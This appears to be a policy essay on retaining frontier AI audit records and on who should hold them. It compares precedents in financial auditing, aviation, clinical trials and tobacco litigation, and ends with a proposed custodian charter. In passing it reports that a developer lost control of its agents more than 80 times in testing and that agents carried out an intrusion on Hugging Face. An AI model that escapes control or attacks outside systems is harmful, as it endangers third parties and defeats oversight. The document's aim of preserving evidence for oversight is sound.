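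| SEC Rule 2-06 | Working papers, emails and other records that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data | 7 years | When the auditor concludes the audit |

The Code sets the longest retention period, ten years, but leaves important gaps. It requires a detailed description of each evaluation, so a company could apparently keep the description for ten years and delete the transcripts much sooner. If a company never releases a model, the ten years may have no start date. The Code also requires companies to keep track of their key decisions on risk, but doesn't clearly apply the ten-year period to those records.

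Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five samples can help a reader understand a test but are a poor way to check it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five random runs have only about a 5% chance of including a case. The right to ask for more is therefore valuable, but only while the company still has the transcripts.

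The shorter period for incidents is odd, because investigators may need those records most. The European Commission text itself warns that information leading up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of it. Companies should therefore keep ordinary transcripts from internal use for perhaps a year, even when nothing seems wrong, and longer once someone reports a problem.

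The American rules on keeping audit records followed the Enron scandal, in which Arthur Andersen's staff destroyed audit documents. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2002) proposed keeping records for five years. The final rule, in the eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records*, requires seven. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* cites the same minimum for audit documentation, which Congress had set in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC rule covers records that contradict the auditor's conclusions as well as those that support them.

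The new version of AS 1215, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, gives auditors 14 days after releasing a report to complete the file. After that they can't delete anything, and anything they add must show the date, the reason and the name of the person who prepared it. An auditor of an AI developer could follow the same rule, publishing a final root on the closing date and a new log entry for each later addition.

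These rules don't bind outside auditors of AI, because the Code applies to the developers that sign it and the American rules apply to financial auditors. The contract should therefore say how long to keep the records. Ten years from the model's release or the company's last use of it, whichever is later, would fit the Code and also cover internal models. If a court case or official inquiry is under way when the period ends, the records should be kept until it finishes.

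The contract should also cover audits that end early. Under AS 1215, a financial auditor who can't complete an audit must still keep the documentation for seven years from the day the work stopped. A similar rule for AI audits would preserve the evidence when a developer withdraws before the auditor can publish anything.

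## Who should hold the records

After an audit, the auditor normally keeps its own file, and the developer keeps the model, the system logs and often the only full set of transcripts. They could also deposit copies with a custodian, an outside body responsible for keeping them safe. The case for a custodian is that people re-examine findings years later, when the auditor or developer may have lost the evidence or refuse to share it, and that an outside body would reduce this risk at a reasonable cost.

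### Do people go back to old findings?

In medicine, access to original trial records has allowed researchers to correct a published finding. In 2001, researchers published a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents and concluded that it was effective and generally well tolerated. In 2015, another team reanalysed the original records and found that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had done more harm than the article reported. Critics had doubted the article for years, but they needed the patients' records to show what was wrong with it.

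On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states sent a letter asking OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. These included material on past tests of its models' hacking skills, earlier intrusions by its agents, and staff complaints about safeguards.

It makes sense to keep all audit files. Most will never be reopened, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter, and transcripts are cheap to store.

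### Do the present holders lose or withhold records?

Companies can lose important evidence without meaning to hide anything. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and recorded over the sounds of the accident. Boeing, which had built the plane, couldn't produce any record of its workers removing the panel at the factory. OpenAI similarly erased the agents' earlier messages when it replaced a system on 6 July 2026.

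Auditors can lose records too, although there is no publicly known case of an AI auditor doing so. Most AI auditors are small, young and dependent on donors. METR was part of another organisation when it tested GPT-4, so responsibility for those records may already have passed from one organisation to another. A developer could also buy its auditor, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire, and would then probably own the auditor's files about it. When people leave, as OpenAI's main contact for METR did, there may be nobody left who can interpret the files.

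California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI is deliberately withholding records. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the overall account and says it has cooperated. But if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get the records, an auditor whose contract ended two years ago is unlikely to do better.

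### Would an outside copy help, and what would it cost?

Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance each year of closing or losing a file. (The figure is invented.) Over ten years, the chance of losing it is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If a second custodian with the same 5% risk also holds a copy, and neither replaces a lost one, the chance of losing both is about 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the remaining holder replaces a lost copy within a month, the chance falls to roughly 0.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking the copies regularly and replacing any that go missing. The calculation assumes the two holders fail independently, which wouldn't be true if the same donor paid for both.

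A custodian with 15 staff might cost about $5 million a year, assuming $250,000 per person and $1.25 million for secure premises and storage. Koivula and Tlaie expect their proposed fund for audits to raise at least $10 million a year from each large developer, so half of one developer's minimum contribution would cover the custodian. That cost seems acceptable for an industry of this size. It is much less certain that a custodian would get the right records and let the right people read them, and other fields have had mixed results with both.

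### What other fields have done

#### Audit papers after Arthur Andersen

In October 2001, as American regulators began to look into Enron, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of Enron documents. They stopped in November, after a subpoena arrived. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later because the jury instructions had been faulty, but by then the firm had given up auditing.

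The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left audit papers with the auditors rather than an outside custodian. It made destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the files. This system mostly works, which is the best argument that AI audits don't need an outside custodian either. But it depends on penalties and inspections that AI auditors don't face, and it can fail. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty because its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and then revised some of the files. Comparing those files with a copy held outside the firm would have exposed the changes.

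#### The air-accident docket

The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a docket for its major investigations, with interview transcripts, photographs, test results and specialists' factual reports. Outsiders can check the Board's reasoning against this evidence, and the parties to an investigation can ask the Board to reconsider if they find new evidence.

The docket leaves out cockpit recordings, which the law forbids the Board to release, although the Board can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. The law also bars anyone from using the Board's own accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These limits make it easier for airlines and crews to cooperate. An AI custodian could similarly release the facts while protecting the most sensitive material.

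The NTSB can demand the evidence. An AI custodian without a similar power would receive only what a contract promised.

#### Aviation reports held by NASA

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. So NASA took over the reports in 1976, and the FAA still pays for the scheme.

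NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the public database, and keeps no record of who sent it. The FAA can't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Pilots and others have sent in around two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports are voluntary and mostly unverified, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

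This arrangement would work well for notes of interviews with a developer's employees. It wouldn't suit test transcripts, because a later auditor needs to know exactly which model and settings produced them.

#### Clinical-trial registries

Drug companies used to publish their successful trials and leave others unpublished. The US National Library of Medicine opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies ignored it until leading medical journals announced that they would reject trials that hadn't been registered at the start. Between May and October 2005, the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

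Registering a clinical trial at the start lets everyone see when its results are missing, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. A 2007 US law requires many trials to report their results within a year of finishing, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. The government had not yet fined anyone in 2020, when DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all.

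A custodian of AI audits should likewise register each audit when it begins, because an audit that a company ended early could otherwise leave no record. The journals' success also suggests that auditors could make a lot of progress without a law if enough of them refused audits whose records they couldn't deposit.

#### The tobacco archive

In 1994, an anonymous source sent a box of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company sued to get them back and lost, and the university put them online. In 1998, settlements with American states forced the tobacco companies to release millions more documents. A foundation created under the main settlement gave UCSF $15 million to build a permanent library and research centre. The library now holds more than 14 million tobacco documents and is a major source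 for research on the industry.

British American Tobacco ran its own reading room in England for the documents it had to disclose. According to a 2004 article in *The Lancet* by Muggli, LeGresley and Hurt, the company watched what visitors were looking for. A developer that stores audit records and controls the reading room could do the same.

The tobacco archive is the strongest precedent for outside custody, but it came only after decades of disease and years of lawsuits. It also depended on luck, because nobody had required the companies to keep most of the records.

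### Could the courts do the job instead?

California's suit against OpenAI shows that courts can help preserve evidence, but that they start late. Three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that a court could punish it for losing them. In the same month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the intrusion. California, which wasn't one of the 15 states, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, four months after the attack.

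California argues in a lawsuit that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

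In response to the state's questions, OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and not all of the incidents were cyberattacks. Voluntary audits hadn't made that number public. But the office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with the office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

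A court may eventually settle who is right and force OpenAI to hand over more. Judges can also order companies to preserve evidence. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing copyright cases against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Courts are still a poor substitute for a custodian:

- **They act after something has gone wrong.** By the time the 15 states wrote to OpenAI, the messages it erased on 6 July had been gone for four weeks. A company has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but California's rules usually protect it from sanctions for data that a computer system overwrote earlier in good faith.
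- **The defendant keeps the originals.** An order to preserve records makes it risky to delete them, but it doesn't move them anywhere safer.
- **They serve the parties to the case.** A judge may seal trade secrets, and the parties often have to return or destroy confidential documents when the case ends. The next auditor may never see them.

A settlement could still create an archive, as one did with tobacco. If California and OpenAI settle, the state could ask OpenAI to deposit its records on all 80 incidents, with rules that let independent researchers read them. But a state shouldn't have to sue each developer to get its records archived.

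### Does anyone already have this mandate?

No public body or private organisation is known to have the job of holding the records of frontier AI audits for later examination.

Some bodies, including the EU's AI Office and the attorney general of Illinois, receive or will receive parts of the records. The public AI Incident Database contains mostly press reports of harm. None of these has a general right to an auditor's transcripts, scoring code and notes. ITPro's account of OpenAI's November agreements does not name anyone who will keep the evidence afterwards.

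The best-known proposals deal with related problems. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which could hold auditors to standards and revoke their accreditation. A records custodian would fit well within this body, but an archive isn't among the eight next steps they recommend. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for auditors to report interference, and the fund they propose could also store records.

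### Five possible designs

| Design | Duty to deposit | Funding | Confidentiality | Rules for readers | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Strong, if a law creates it | A yearly budget that politicians can cut | Good against competitors; weaker against other agencies | Set by law, but the state can refuse | Strong; another agency would normally inherit the records |
| Independent statutory board | Strong | A compulsory levy, if the law provides one | Strong, if the law limits use in court | Set by law, with appeals to a court | Good, though a legislature can abolish it |
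| Industry-funded non-profit | Only by contract | Good while companies keep paying | Good against outsiders | Companies may influence them | Weak, unless the charter names a successor |
| University archive | By contract or court settlement | Grants, or an endowment | Weak against subpoenas | Experienced staff; academics may get priority | Good; universities tend to outlive companies |
| Escrow | Only by contract | Modest fees | Strong until release | Only the people and conditions in the contract | Depends on the agent and a named replacement |

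A government agency could most easily compel developers to deposit records, but its interests may conflict with those of readers. In 2007, NASA refused to release the results of a survey of about 24,000 pilots, partly because publication could hurt the airlines' business. It released an edited version after an outcry in Congress. NASA withheld the results even though it has no duty to promote airlines, so a government that hopes to win an AI race could easily withhold records to protect its leading developers.

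A statutory board would have some protection from daily politics. Its members would serve fixed terms, and a levy would fund it, so it wouldn't have to ask companies or Congress for money every year. But in 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended, and the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the provision didn't survive in the Senate. A law creating a board to keep the records should therefore specify who gets them if the board closes.

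Companies could set up a non-profit to hold the records much sooner than Congress could create a board, but the non-profit might not last. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, initially ran the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Meridian later closed, and the Forum took over. That may be harmless for a fund that awards research grants, but if it happened to an archive, the developers' industry body would control the evidence about its own members.

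Universities have the best record of opening difficult archives, thanks to UCSF, but they can promise more confidentiality than the law allows. From 2001, researchers for Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay secret until they died. The British authorities sought the tapes through the American courts, and police received some of them in 2013. The college then offered to return interviews to the interviewees, so historians may lose much of the collection.

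In an escrow, an agent holds something for two parties and releases it only under conditions they have agreed on. Software buyers use escrow to get the source code if their supplier goes bankrupt. CLOCKSS, a non-profit funded by publishers and libraries, similarly keeps copies of academic journals at 12 libraries around the world and makes a journal free to everyone if it disappears from the web. An audit escrow could release records if a serious incident occurs, the auditor closes or is sold, or someone formally challenges a published finding. But nobody can foresee every good reason to examine the records, so the agreed conditions may leave some out.

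An independent statutory board funded by a levy would be the best permanent custodian, because the law would require the records to be deposited and companies couldn't withdraw the funding. Until a law creates one, a university should hold the records in escrow under contracts with auditors and developers. Universities are long-lived and have experienced archivists, and the contracts could require the university to transfer everything to a statutory board later. The auditors that have adopted AEF-1 could start by making deposit a standard term of their contracts.

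### Objections

#### One store would attract thieves

In 2015, the US government revealed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. A collection of records on every developer's weaknesses, including working attacks and raw chains of thought, would be a similarly attractive target.

The custodian can reduce the danger by not being able to read what it holds. The auditor encrypts the file before depositing it and splits the key among five people or organisations, so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. Three points are enough to draw a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², but infinitely many such curves pass through any two. For example,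 the points (1, 12), (2, 21) and (3, 34) fit only y = 7 + 3x + 2x², so the key is 7. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a slightly different arithmetic.)

The key to the file can be split among five holders so that any three shares open it. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share to a thief within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least three shares is about 0.12%. Splitting the key also protects against carelessness. If each holder has a 10% chance of mislaying a share, the chance of losing at least three, which would make the file unreadable, is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

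Encryption prevents anyone from searching the archive for a pattern across many audits without decrypting the files. An unencrypted catalogue listing each audit's date, models, scope and hash would help researchers find the right audit. Developers should keep their own model weights and be required to preserve them, since storing them centrally would add a great deal of risk for little benefit.

#### Courts could demand the records, so people will be less candid

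Evaluators might not write down their suspicions, and employees might refuse to talk at all, if they fear that the records could later be used in court. The Boston College tapes show that this fear is reasonable.

A custodian adds little legal exposure for most of the file, though, because a court can already demand transcripts, settings and logs from the developer, and working notes from the auditor. Depositing the records mainly makes it harder for either of them to lose the records before a court demands them.

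Interview notes need more protection. The auditor can follow NASA's example by removing names and identifying details before depositing the notes and keeping no list that links them to people. This makes the notes less useful because later readers can't go back to the source, but it leaves no record of who said what for a court to obtain. The auditor has to do this routinely because it shouldn't destroy anything after a subpoena arrives or once it expects a lawsuit.

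A contract can't override a court order. Only a law could give evaluators' opinions the kind of protection that NTSB reports have, and that law should leave the underlying facts available to courts. Otherwise, a company could hide evidence by depositing it with the record holder.

#### The companies may capture the custodian

KPMG got the secret inspection lists from people at the PCAOB, at least one of whom hoped for a job at the firm. Staff at a small custodian would face the same temptation from rich developers. Developers could also influence the custodian less visibly, by funding a new building or helping to write its rules on trade secrets.

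A company has less to gain from corrupting a custodian than an auditor, because a custodian doesn't judge anyone. The custodian mainly decides who may read the records, so companies would try to influence those decisions. The charter should limit its discretion with fixed grounds for refusal, a deadline, an outside appeal and a public list of every request and its outcome. Splitting the key into five shares also helps, because even a developer that controlled its auditor would have only two of them. It couldn't open the file alone or stop the other three holders from opening it.

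#### Governments may claim secrecy

A file on a model's ability to provide information about nuclear weapons or to attack power grids could contain state secrets. The American government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, though nuclear weapons information can be secret even if a private company produced it. Records held by a federal agency would come under the government's control and be easier to classify. This is a good reason to prefer a custodian outside the executive branch.

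A second copy in another country would make it harder for one government to close the whole archive. But export controls or secrecy laws may forbid sending some files abroad, and a custodian has to obey them. No design fully solves this problem, and a custodian that claims to have solved it shouldn't be trusted with sensitive files. Unless the law forbids it, the custodian could still publish the hash of each file and the number of files that a government has closed, so that readers would know something was missing, though not what it was.

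### A minimal charter

An auditor, a developer and a university could sign the following terms now. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Registration.** The auditor registers each audit with the custodian before work starts. The custodian publishes the names of both sides, the date and the general subject.
2. **Deposit.** The auditor deposits its complete file within 14 days of releasing its report. If the audit ends early, the deadline is 14 days after the work stops. The developer may not block or edit a deposit.
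3. **Material that stays with the developer.** The developer preserves the tested models, their filters and any records too sensitive to leave its premises. It gives the custodian a list and a hash of each item, and lets the custodian check once a year that everything is still there.
4. **Copies and keys.** The custodian keeps encrypted copies in at least two places, tests them every three months and replaces any that fail. The auditor, the developer, the custodian, a second university and a retired judge each hold one share of the key. Any three can open a file.
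5. **Readers.** Regulators, later auditors of the same developer and qualified researchers may apply to read a file. The key holders must open it for an approved reader after a serious incident, a formal challenge to a finding, or the sale or closure of the auditor or developer. They may also open it for any other reason that three of them accept.
6. **Refusals.** The custodian answers each request within 30 days. It may refuse only to protect personal data, trade secrets, security or a legal duty of secrecy, and must first consider a redacted copy or supervised reading. An independent panel hears appeals. The custodian publishes every request, decision and reason, but may withhold the names of individual readers.
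7. **Legal demands.** The custodian tells the auditor and the developer about any subpoena unless the law forbids it, challenges demands that are too broad, and obeys valid orders. It promises nobody more secrecy than the law allows.
8. **Money.** The developer pays the full cost of storage at the time of the deposit and can't get it back. The custodian takes no other money from developers and publishes its accounts.
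9. **Control.** Current employees, investors and contractors of developers may not sit on the custodian's board. Members serve one term of six years, and only a court or a two-thirds vote of the other members can remove them.
10. **Time.** The custodian keeps each file for ten years after the model's release or last internal use, whichever is later, and for longer if a case or inquiry is still open.
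11. **Succession.** Two people on the custodian's staff must know how to find and restore every file, and a written guide must let a stranger do the same. If a key holder leaves, the remaining holders appoint a replacement within 60 days and issue new shares. If the custodian closes, a successor named in the contract receives the files, the catalogue and the unspent money. No developer or industry body may be that successor.
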